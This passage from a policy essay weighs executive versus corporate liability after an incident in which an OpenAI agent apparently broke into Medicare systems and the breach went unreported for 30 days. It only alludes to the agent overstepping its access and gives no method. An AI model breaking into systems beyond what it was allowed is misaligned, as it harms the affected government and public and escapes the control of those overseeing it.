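Executives can change far more than engineers can. After the Medicare breach, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI's officers "need to be held accountable". There is some precedent for this. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after inspectors repeatedly found rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to, not that he intended any harm.

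That standard suits AI companies because executives can't escape it by avoiding bad news. But imprisoning executives for failures that nobody in the industry had anticipated would be harsh, and the threat of prison might encourage them to conceal incidents. A narrower rule would punish only executives who knew of a serious incident and missed the legal deadline for reporting it.

#### Liability for the organisation

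An organisation can pay compensation that no engineer could afford, and it can fix the process that allowed the mistake. Holding it responsible also means victims don't have to work out which of 300 employees was at fault. Since 2011, Britain has held companies criminally liable for failing to prevent bribery on their behalf, unless they had adequate procedures in place. The offence suggested in Australia takes a similar approach.

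The main weakness of fining a company is that shareholders pay while the managers who took the risk may keep their bonuses. Fining a ministry makes even less sense, since taxpayers would pay. Officials and officers therefore have to answer individually, through discipline or dismissal.

The organisation should compensate victims even if no individual did anything wrong, while individuals should be punished for what they knew, hid or falsely signed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would pay for the government's investigation and repairs. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asks what the company owed the people who had to deal with the result, and covering these costs seems the least it could owe. The engineer who gave the agent its task would probably face no penalty, but whoever decided to wait 30 days would have to explain that decision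 in person.
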